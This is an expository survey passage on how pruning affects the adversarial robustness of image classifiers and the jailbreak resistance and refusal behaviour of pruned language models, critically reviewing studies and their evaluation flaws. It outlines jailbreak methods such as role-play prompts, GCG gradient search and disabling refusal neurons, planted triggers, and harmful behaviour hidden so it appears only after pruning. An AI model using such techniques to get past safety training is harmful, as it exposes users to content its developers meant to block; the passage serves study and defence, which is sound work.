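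The fast gradient sign method computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the error $\mathcal{L}$, then moves every pixel by the whole budget $\epsilon$ in one step. This is the best possible attack only if the error keeps rising in those directions.

Suppose that shifting one input by $d$ changes the right class's lead to $(d - 0.5)^2 - 0.05$. The lead starts at 0.2, and its slope at $d = 0$ is negative, so the attacker increases $d$. With a budget of 1, FGSM jumps straight to $d = 1$, where the lead is 0.2 again, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches $d = 0.3$ after three steps, where the lead is −0.01 and the model gives the wrong answer.

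PGD can also fail if it takes too few steps, or steps so large that it jumps back and forth over the vulnerable region. When a model is very confident, its error can be so close to zero that the computed slope rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. AutoAttack reduces these risks by combining other attacks with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses two different measures of error. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

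Running the same weak attack on a dense model and its pruned version can give an unfair comparison. Pruning and retraining change a model's confidence and the shape of its loss surface, which may weaken the attack more on one model than on the other. If the attack is weakened more on the pruned model, that model will look more robust even if a better attack could fool both equally often.

### Large gains in a study from 2026

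This problem makes it hard to interpret the most striking recent result for ordinary classifiers. In August 2026, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini reported in *Domain-Aware Pruning* that a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed was much harder to fool than the dense original. They wanted a classifier trained on some kinds of pictures, such as photos, paintings and sketches, to work on unfamiliar kinds, such as cartoons. They froze the trained weights and learned which to keep, favouring those that further training would adjust in the same direction for every kind of training picture.

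The table shows accuracy on the kinds of pictures the model had trained on.

| Budget | FGSM: dense | FGSM: sparse | PGD: dense | PGD: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| 2/255 | 80.5% | 88.4% | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| 4/255 | 72.5% | 81.6% | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| 8/255 | 65.1% | 71.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% |

The dense model's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. At 8/255, the model seems to be 65% accurate under FGSM, but ten steps of PGD reduce this to less than 6%.

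The sparse model's 34-point advantage over the dense model under PGD at 2/255 is far too large to be noise, and the advantage was still 15 points on a second set of images. At 8/255, both models' accuracy nearly collapsed, and the sparse model was slightly less accurate than the dense one on unfamiliar kinds of images (4.1% against 4.4%).

Sazdar and colleagues suggest that the weights they removed were also the ones that attacks exploit, though they acknowledge they have no theory to show this. There are at least two other explanations. One is that the attack was weaker against the sparse model. PGD took only five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, with each step half the size of the budget. The researchers also did not run AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues call ten steps a bare minimum that often gives poor results.

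The other explanation is that the pruned model had extra training, with nothing comparable for the dense model. The researchers spent 100,000 steps learning which weights to keep, and choosing weights can change what a network does as much as adjusting them can. A stronger attack on the same two models would test the first explanation, and an attack on a dense model given the same amount of extra training would test the second. Until those tests are done, the result is promising for small budgets but isn't evidence of robustness at the usual budget.

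### Choosing which robust weights to keep

Adversarial pruning starts from a different goal, which is to make a network small without losing its resistance to attack. Piras and colleagues write the task as

$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i),$$

where $\theta$ contains the network's weights, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and $k$ is the number of weights to keep. The inner part is the same as in adversarial training, while the outer part looks for the mask that keeps the error on the altered images low. Ordinary pruning considers only the unaltered images, so it may remove a weight that matters only under attack.

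HYDRA, which Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a widely used way to search for the mask. It starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every weight $w_i$ a score $s_i$, initially in proportion to the weight's size. The weights stay fixed while the program repeats three steps:

1. Keep the $k$ weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
2. Generate adversarial examples against this pruned network and calculate its error on them.
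3. Adjust the scores to reduce that error.

The third step needs a trick, because a small change to a score usually leaves the mask the same and so has no effect on the error. HYDRA pretends that the mask rises and falls smoothly with the score. If $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to the weight's value in the pruned network, the update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \eta\, g_i w_i.$$

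Suppose that only one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, can stay, and that each weight's score starts at the weight's own value. The slopes are 0.2 for the first and −1.2 for the second, so the network would resist the attack better if the first weight were smaller and the second larger. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first score falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the second rises to $0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.3 = 0.48$. The second weight now has the higher score and stays, whereas magnitude pruning would have kept the first because it is larger.

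After the search selects a mask, further adversarial training adjusts the remaining weights. A later method called HARP also learns how many weights to keep in each layer.

### Retesting the methods with AutoAttack

By 2024 there were many such methods, and nobody could tell which worked best because researchers had tested them with different networks, sparsity levels and attacks. Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and identified 26 methods. They say researchers had tested 9 of these with AutoAttack (their table marks 10) and the rest mainly with PGD. A few of the methods are older than AutoAttack. Even researchers who used AutoAttack often ran it on only a few of their models.

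The researchers then pruned networks with ten of the methods for which they had working code, and ran AutoAttack on every test image with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first table shows ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after unstructured pruning. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy. Only methods that prune after training have a dense model to compare with, and PwoA uses HARP's dense model.

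| Method | When it prunes | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ADMM | after training | 79.1 / 44.4 | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.6 | 71.2 / 37.2 |
| HYDRA | after training | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 |
| HARP | after training | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 |
| PwoA | after training | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 |
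| MAD | after training | 80.3 / 43.5 | 73.7 / 41.1 | 70.7 / 39.0 | 58.9 / 29.3 |
| Li20 | before training | – | 77.4 / 41.3 | 73.5 / 39.3 | 59.4 / 31.4 |
| RST | before training | – | 60.9 / 14.3 | 56.9 / 16.8 | 48.9 / 15.2 |
| RobustBird | before training | – | 78.2 / 43.4 | 79.3 / 44.6 | 69.4 / 37.1 |
| TwinRep | during training | – | 76.4 / 42.9 | 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 36.1 |
| FlyingBird | during training | – | 80.7 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 75.4 / 42.0 |

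At 90% sparsity, the five methods with a dense model lost between 0.7 and 4.1 points of robust accuracy. At 99%, the losses ranged from 4 points for HARP to more than 20 for PwoA. HARP's result is impressive, because it kept 92% of the dense model's robust accuracy with a hundredth of its weights. RST is an unusual case. It only chooses weights from a random network and never trains them, yet its networks still have some robustness. (The researchers could not reproduce the published results for RST and MAD, so both methods may be better than they look here.)

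The results for VGG-16, an older and larger network, are similar.

| Method | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ADMM | 74.7 / 41.6 | 74.8 / 39.9 | 72.7 / 38.4 | 57.7 / 31.3 |
| HYDRA | 78.1 / 42.8 | 78.3 / 43.8 | 76.6 / 42.6 | 70.6 / 35.6 |
| HARP | 80.2 / 45.1 | 80.7 / 42.8 | 80.3 / 41.2 | 79.4 / 42.0 |
| PwoA | 80.2 / 45.1 | 67.5 / 30.5 | 65.9 / 26.4 | 58.4 / 15.4 |
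| MAD | 76.1 / 40.3 | 72.1 / 39.8 | 70.5 / 38.1 | 43.4 / 25.9 |
| Li20 | – | 75.7 / 39.3 | 69.3 / 38.3 | 58.5 / 31.2 |
| RST | – | 75.8 / 27.0 | 71.5 / 23.9 | 64.2 / 14.8 |
| RobustBird | – | 74.0 / 41.6 | 76.2 / 41.8 | 67.9 / 37.5 |
| TwinRep | – | 75.4 / 41.8 | 74.2 / 40.8 | 70.0 / 38.5 |
| FlyingBird | – | 76.7 / 44.0 | 75.2 / 44.5 | 72.5 / 40.5 |

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to stay above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on both networks. Both set the number of weights each layer keeps instead of pruning every layer equally. Piras and colleagues tested whether setting sparsity layer by layer matters more than scoring weights in a sophisticated way. They combined plain magnitude pruning with LAMP, a formula that takes little compute to divide the sparsity among layers. At 99% sparsity, adding LAMP raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 from 30.0% to 37.0%, higher than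 five of the ten methods in the first table. Uneven pruning may help for the same reason that sparing the small first layer helped in Biswas's network for detecting attacks.

Results on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, were less consistent. Five of the ten methods did not originally support SVHN, and the researchers had trouble training some of the models. The table shows HYDRA and HARP, which worked on both networks.

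| Method and network | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, ResNet-18 | 90.5 / 44.7 | 91.0 / 44.1 | 89.9 / 45.3 | 85.7 / 34.2 |
| HARP, ResNet-18 | 90.7 / 42.1 | 93.0 / 45.4 | 92.8 / 46.0 | 93.4 / 34.4 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 88.6 / 45.7 | 87.9 / 45.9 | 88.0 / 44.6 | 80.9 / 40.3 |
| HARP, VGG-16 | 88.7 / 44.6 | 92.7 / 44.0 | 92.3 / 44.2 | 90.6 / 44.4 |

HARP's ResNet-18 was more robust at 90% and 95% sparsity than before pruning. Its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, which suggests that the dense model could have improved with more training even without pruning.

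Removing whole filters usually did more harm than removing the same share of individual weights. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 41.6% with filter pruning and 45.4% with weight pruning. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.3% for filter pruning and 42.9% for weight pruning.

The ranking also depends on the budget. Piras and colleagues ran another attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, which shows the drop in robust accuracy as the budget grows. Of the top three methods, HARP was usually the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird near 8/255 and HYDRA at larger ones. A method can therefore rank first partly because it suits the benchmark's budget.

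### How far the original claims fell

The researchers compared their results with published ones that came from PGD alone. The table shows unstructured pruning on CIFAR-10.

| Method and network | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Retested, AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ADMM, ResNet-18 | 93.75% (retested at 90%) | 47.0% | 43.7% | 3.3 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.1% | 43.4% | 5.7 |
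| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.3% | 42.9% | 6.4 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 51.0% | 46.5% | 4.5 |
| R-ADMM, VGG-16 | 93.75% (retested at 90%) | 45.0% | 39.9% | 5.1 |
| RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.1% | 41.6% | 5.5 |
| FlyingBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 4.5 |

Scores fell by 1.7 to 6.4 points when retested, including the results at 95% sparsity and those for filter pruning. These falls are as large as many of the differences between methods. For example, TwinRep had a higher published score than RobustBird on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but a slightly lower one when retested.

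Weak attacks may not explain the whole fall, because Piras and colleagues pruned the networks again and may not have reproduced every model exactly. The fall also doesn't show that pruned models are especially easy to overrate, because dense models do worse under AutoAttack than under PGD too. In *Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025), an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 scored 56.1% under PGD and 48.0% under AutoAttack.

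### Newer methods

HYDRA and HARP have a weakness at the cut-off between weights that stay and weights that go. If many scores lie close to it, a tiny change can swap a lot of weights. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to make the choice more stable. Their method looks for the most harmful small change $z$ to the scores, and then adjusts the scores so that the network does well even after that change:

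$$\min_s \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|} \hat{\mathcal{L}}\big(w \odot M(s + z, k)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the mask that keeps the $k$ highest scores, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the error on adversarial examples, and $\gamma$ limits the change in each layer $l$. This makes the pruning stage 6% to 18% slower.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18, whose dense version scored 49.4%, and the ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, whose dense version scored 36.8%.

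| Sparsity | CIFAR-10: HARP | CIFAR-10: HARP with S2AP | ImageNet: HARP | ImageNet: HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 24.1% | 25.6% |
| 95% | 48.3% | 49.5% | 21.1% | 22.1% |
| 99% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 12.9% | 15.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the S2AP networks with 80% to 95% of their weights removed are slightly more robust than the dense network. But the dense network trained for 100 passes through the data, and the pruned ones trained for 120 more. The S2AP networks also finished training with a technique that makes a network resist harmful changes to its weights. This technique is known to make dense networks more robust too, but the dense network in this comparison was trained without it.

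The results from before finetuning are more informative. With 90% of its weights removed, HARP's ResNet-18 already had a robust accuracy of 49.4%, the same as the dense network's. S2AP raised this only to 49.6%, and at 95% sparsity it lowered robust accuracy from 49.0% to 48.4%. It helped much more in some extreme cases, such as VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 36.4%. S2AP is therefore a modest improvement at moderate sparsity, and most weights in these networks seem unnecessary for resisting attacks on small images.

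On ImageNet, however, even the improved method lost 11 of the dense network's 37 points at 90% sparsity. The researchers pruned and finetuned for fewer passes there, so longer training might recover some of the loss. They also report what they believe is the first adversarial pruning of a vision transformer. S2AP improved the pruned transformer's robust accuracy by about one point, but without a result for the dense model, we can't tell how much robustness it lost to pruning.

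Jung and Song combine several pruned copies of one network. They make 12 copies using four pruning rules and different parts of the training data, and these copies tend to fail on different images. They then select a small group that together has a fifth as many weights as the original network. For each image, the program adds copies one at a time and stops when the combined answer seems reliable.

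On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ensemble had an ordinary accuracy of 86.1% and a robust accuracy of 48.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.1% and 48.0% for the dense network. The ensemble therefore seems to lose almost no accuracy at 80% sparsity. Always using the whole ensemble, without early stopping, barely changed the result.

At 50% sparsity, early stopping raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.4%. Jung and Song suggest that the copies in large ensembles conflict with each other. However, standard attacks aren't designed for a model that can change how many copies it uses from one image to the next. An attack may follow a gradient computed for three copies and then face a different number. If attacks were failing for this reason, we would expect a gain that appears only when the model can change the number of copies.

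Some of the comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the other methods' ordinary and AutoAttack accuracies match the 2024 benchmark to two decimal places, so they probably come from networks that were trained differently. At 95%, five of the other methods are listed with AutoAttack accuracy from the benchmark's 95% column but ordinary accuracy from its 99% column. This makes ordinary accuracy look two points lower than it was for FlyingBird and four points lower for HYDRA.

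### Hardware faults and planted triggers

Chip faults can also damage a network after deployment, for example when a memory cell fails and leaves a weight stuck at zero. A pruned network might be more vulnerable to such faults because it has fewer weights to spare. Dangarikar and Merkel tested this in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), using a small, adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits. They pruned the smallest weights, retrained the network and then set more weights to zero to imitate faults. The table shows accuracy under PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

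| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3% ± 1.5 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3% ± 1.3 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning made little difference. With 40% faults, the results varied too much between runs to show which level of pruning is safest, and with 80% faults, every network was close to guessing. Adversarial training had a clearer effect, making networks lose ordinary accuracy at lower fault rates.

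Pruning also did less harm than random damage in this experiment. Removing the smallest 40% of the weights and then retraining left accuracy under attack unchanged at 91%, while zeroing a random 40% without retraining cut it to 60% on average. The network and the task are very simple, though, and Zhang found that pruned vision transformers were much more fragile than dense ones when parts of them failed.

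Pruning can also help remove planted triggers. An attacker who controls some of the training data can teach a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears, such as a sticker on a road sign. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed the neurons that were least active on clean images, since a trigger often relies on neurons that are otherwise idle. They then showed that an attacker can defeat this defence by making the trigger rely on the same neurons as ordinary images, so they added finetuning on clean data. In some cases, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4%. Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) instead removes neurons for which a small, harmful change makes the classifier more likely to give the attacker's answer. A good test of either method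 has to include triggers designed to survive it. Passing that test would not show that the pruned classifier resists adversarial examples, which need no planted trigger.

### What a fair comparison needs

As in studies of explanation, researchers should compare the pruned network with a dense one that has had the same further training, including the adversarial examples and any special finetuning. In Jung and Song's method, for example, the dense network gets 100 passes, and pruning, finetuning and combining the copies add another 140. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because many of the reported gains are only a point or two.

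Studies of pruned classifiers also need to compare models with similar ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training tends to raise robust accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy, and the last stage of training can shift this balance. When HARP removed 90% of ResNet-18's weights in the 2024 benchmark, robust accuracy fell by 4.1 points but ordinary accuracy rose by 2.1. Some of the lost robustness may therefore come from a shift in this balance rather than from pruning itself. Training several versions of each model with different balances would show whether the pruned model is less robust at every level of ordinary accuracy.

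A developer with limited memory should compare a pruned large network with a small dense one that has the same number of weights. The 2019 work that introduced the R-ADMM method, cited by Merkle and colleagues, found that a large network pruned after training was more robust than an unpruned network of about the same size. Pruning can therefore be the better way to make a small robust classifier, even if the pruned network is less robust than the original large one.

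A robustness test has to attack the model that people will use. Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet-56 classified 32.7% of images correctly when the attack used the original dense network to design the changes to the images, but only 25.3% when it used the pruned network. If a defence switches parts of the model on and off, the attacker should know the rule for switching and look for changes that work whichever parts are active. AutoAttack is a good minimum test for an ordinary pruned network, but a defence like this also needs an attack designed for it.

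## Safety tests of pruned language models

Someone attacking a chat model can write any prompt, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to keep changes to the image small. An attack on a chat model succeeds if the model answers a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call a prompt written to get around this training a jailbreak.

Pruning can make jailbreaks either more or less likely to work, depending on how many weights it removes, which ones, and how well the developer had trained the model to refuse. All the evidence comes from pruned models, because the weight-sparse language models described earlier only continue code or simple stories and have no refusals to test.

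### What the tests measure

The basic measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually test the requests both on their own and inside jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks are written by hand, such as a request to play a character with no rules, and others are found by automatic search. One common search method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes a harmful answer more likely, much as PGD uses gradients to alter the pixels of an image.

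A good safety test includes harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python program?", as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Refusing these harmless requests is called over-refusal. The test should also measure general ability, since a pruned model may fail to give harmful answers only because it can no longer answer anything well.

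Safety tests also need a way to identify refusals. With thousands of answers to check, researchers usually use another language model or search for phrases such as "I cannot". Both methods misclassify some answers, and pruning can change how often this happens.

### How damage can look like safety

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it 420 harmful requests and had another model sort its answers into coherent refusals, incoherent failures and coherent harmful answers.

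| Weights removed | Refused | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

At 50% sparsity, the model refused little more than half as often as before pruning, and a fifth of its answers made no sense, although the last column alone makes it look safest at that level. Among its coherent answers, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%. The declines at 10% and 20% sparsity are only about 8 and 14 requests, so they could be due to chance, but the decline at 50% is too large for that.

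Toxicity tests have the same problem. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned LLaMA-2 models and gave them prompts that tend to produce offensive text. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity scores dropped almost to zero because the output was no longer language and the classifier didn't flag it as offensive. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, where a broken model still has to pick an answer, bias mostly stayed the same or increased. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting safety and perplexity together.

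### Two studies from 2024

The best-known evidence that pruning can help models resist jailbreaks comes from Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models, without finetuning. They put 225 harmful tasks into each of ten handwritten jailbreaks, for a total of 2,250 prompts.

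LLaMA-2 Chat, which had the most safety training, improved the most. At 20% sparsity its refusal rate was 8.5% higher on average across five kinds of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

Damage to the model is unlikely to explain the safety gain at 20% pruning. Hasan and colleagues counted every attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer was wrong or irrelevant, so a model that produced nonsense would have looked less safe. This might explain part of the decline in safety at 30%. General ability also fell only slightly at 20%, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropping from 48.3% to 47.5%. But such tests don't measure whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

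Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model attend less to the jailbreak text around a harmful request. They measured how much of the attention from words in the request went to other words in the request rather than to the jailbreak text. This share also peaked at 20% sparsity. The match gives their explanation some support, but they tested so few sparsity levels that it could be a coincidence.

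Their other tests are less convincing. On a standard set of harmful requests placed in the same jailbreaks, the unpruned model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the model at 20% sparsity refused 5,706. The GCG attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model, 5 at 10% sparsity, 4 at 20%, none at 30% and 4 at 40%. The researchers call the result at 30% statistically significant, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09, even before correcting for the four comparisons.

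Two months later, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models to about half their size, either by pruning with the 2:4 pattern or by rounding the weights to 8 bits. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on general knowledge and on eight aspects of trustworthiness: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness. Rounding lowered no score by more than 3 points, while pruning lowered the scores on at least three aspects by more than 5 points.

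### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that Hong and colleagues removed far more weights. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2 7B, so pruning 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the model. Hasan and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared by 30%, and that pruning attention layers alone worked better than pruning the whole model.

The studies also measured different things. Only part of the trustworthiness benchmark concerns harmful requests. One of its robustness tests, for example, asks whether a model can still classify a sentence correctly after someone has altered a few words. Hong and colleagues also treated any answer outside the expected set as a refusal, and what a refusal did to the score depended on the test:

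- In the test with altered sentences, it counted as a wrong answer.
- In the privacy tests, it counted as safe, because the model had leaked nothing.
- In the ethics tests, it counted as recognising an immoral action.
- In the fairness tests, it counted as a negative decision, so a model that refused everyone would look perfectly fair.

The same change in behaviour can therefore raise one score and lower another. The 8-bit version of LLaMA-2 Chat looked fairer in one test largely because it refused more than half of the questions, at similar rates for men and women.

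The calibration data, a sample of text that methods such as Wanda use to choose which weights to remove, may also affect the results. Hong and colleagues found SparseGPT so sensitive to this sample that they averaged results from three random samples. The gain that Hasan and colleagues report appears to come from a single pruned model at each sparsity, so we don't know how much it would change with a different sample.

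The effect also depends on the model. Hong and colleagues saw some gains from pruning LLaMA-2 Chat, which they compare to the earlier result, but the gains were inconsistent across models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights linked to harmful answers increased refusals in models with safety training and decreased them in models without it.

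These differences are enough to make the two studies compatible, but it's unclear which difference matters most. To find out, researchers would have to prune one model in several ways and give every version the same prompts.

### Removing weights to make a model safer

Hasan and colleagues used an ordinary pruning method, which happened to increase refusals. In April 2026, Si, Li and colleagues, in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, instead chose which weights to remove in order to reduce harmful answers. They collected examples of a model's own safe and unsafe answers, gave each weight a Wanda score for each kind of answer, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one.

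Suppose one weight scores 0.6 on unsafe answers and 0.2 on safe ones, while another scores 2 on both. The method removes the first weight because its ratio of unsafe to safe scores is 3, compared with 1 for the second. The second weight contributes more to unsafe answers, but it contributes just as much to safe ones. Ordinary Wanda pruning would also consider how large a weight's scores are.

The program removes 10% of the weights in one part of the model at a time and stops after removing about 3% of all the weights. At each step, it tries several possible removals and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely without making safe ones much less likely. The table shows the results before and after pruning. The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful. Another language model scored the usefulness of the answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

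| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B (finetuned version) | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

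Pruning sharply reduced unsafe answers in every model. Four automatic jailbreak methods succeeded against Mistral-7B 46% to 54% of the time before pruning and 1% to 22% of the time afterward. But every model also became less useful, and Mistral-7B refused twice as many harmless requests. These side effects are larger than the "minimal utility loss" that Si and colleagues describe.

After pruning, Mistral-7B was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate rose from 56% to 93% for harmful requests and from 23% to 46% for harmless ones, widening the gap from 33 to 47 points. The increase in refusals of harmful requests therefore comes partly from the model distinguishing them better and partly from a greater tendency to refuse anything suspicious.

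Pruning can also reduce unsafe answers by damaging the model. When Si and colleagues used a cruder version of the method, removing 3% of the weights evenly across Mistral-7B in a single step, unsafe answers fell by half, to 11.2%. But the model's usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 2.70, so it had lost much of its ability to answer anything.

The reported rates of unsafe answers are probably too low. An answer counted as unsafe only if a safety classifier flagged it and it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The list includes the single word "illegal", so an answer that warned that something was illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe. This affects the rates both before and after pruning, but it would exaggerate the improvement if pruning made such warnings more common. The researchers also used the same classifier to choose the examples that guided the pruning,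 so the method may partly have learned what the classifier misses. A second model agreed with the classifier's labels 84% of the time.

A developer could also instruct the unpruned model to put safety first. In the same tests, a long prompt of this kind eliminated unsafe answers from Mistral-7B and gave more protection against jailbreaks. The model scored 7.33 for usefulness, but it refused 60% of the harmless requests, and the prompt added 775 tokens to every conversation.

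### Switching off neurons during training

Safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights, which makes it easier to lose. In *Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026), Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to make models less dependent on so few parts. Their method prunes only during training, and the finished model is as dense as the original.

They first identify the neurons that refusals depend on most. They then continue training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, switching off more of these neurons as training proceeds, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse using the remaining neurons. Finally, they switch all the neurons back on, so the model has both its original means of refusing and the new ones.

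The table shows the results before and after this training. The first results column gives the share of harmful requests the model answered when the researchers reworded them in ten ways, such as adding a supposed expert's endorsement. The second gives a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the model's harmful answers were after an attacker disabled some of its neurons.

| Model | Reworded harmful requests answered | Harmfulness after tampering | Harmless requests refused |
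|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.6% → 13.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% → 17.8% | 0.81 → 0.11 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1% → 33.0% | 0.74 → 0.33 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.8% → 27.2% | 0.79 → 0.13 | 3% → 1% |

The models became harder to jailbreak even though the training included no jailbreaks. General ability changed little on most tests, with the largest loss at 3.7 points, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. The low over-refusal rates are limited evidence, because they were measured on only 100 requests and the training included 150 others from the same collection.

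Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran a control that many pruning studies lack, giving Gemma-2-2B the same training with every neuron left on. Its harmfulness after tampering fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, switching off all the chosen neurons from the start gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23. The extra training therefore explains some of the improvement, but which neurons are switched off, and when, explains more. The comparison covers only tampering with one model, so it does not show how much of the protection against reworded requests comes from the extra training alone.

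The models also resisted attacks reasonably well when the attacker could disable three times as many neurons, with scores of 0.25 to 0.39. The tests did not include attackers who retrain the model, which anyone with a copy of the weights could do.

This approach may make auditing harder. If only a few neurons control refusals, an auditor can study them, but an attacker can also disable them. Spreading the same behaviour across more of the model should protect it better but leave the auditor with a larger circuit to trace. Nobody has yet measured this trade-off. Refusals may not always be so concentrated. When Elluru and colleagues pruned the 30 parts of LLaVA that seemed most important for refusals, the model refused as often as when they pruned 30 random parts.

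### Testing the model that people will use

An auditor needs to test a model's safety again after pruning, even if the model was safe before and remains capable. When Hong and colleagues rounded LLaMA-2 Chat to 3 bits with one method, its general knowledge score fell by only 3 points, but its fairness score fell by about 10. With another method, the model answered 80% of prompts designed to elicit toxic text, compared with 10% to 60% for less compressed versions. The model seemed to have stopped following its instructions, including the one not to produce toxic content.

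*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) warns that someone can also deliberately hide harmful behaviour in a model so that it appears only after pruning. Even a perfect audit of the unpruned model would miss this.

The auditor therefore has to test the exact compressed model that people will use. If the developer prunes it again with different calibration data, that is a new model and needs new tests. These should include:

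- **Harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.** As with image classifiers, automatic attacks should target the pruned model itself.
- **Harmless requests that look harmful.** Without these, better judgement looks the same as refusing more of everything.
- **Ordinary tasks.** The auditor should count incoherent answers separately and not as refusals.

Testers should also break down the results by type of harm and by the people affected, since pruning can damage some abilities much more than others. If the developer monitors the model with features from a sparse autoencoder, those features need separate checks.

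An auditor can easily miss a real change with a small test set. Suppose that pruning lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 85%, so the model gives 50% more harmful answers. An auditor who tests each model on different prompts would need about 700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the number needed, because the auditor can look at the prompts where the models' responses differ.

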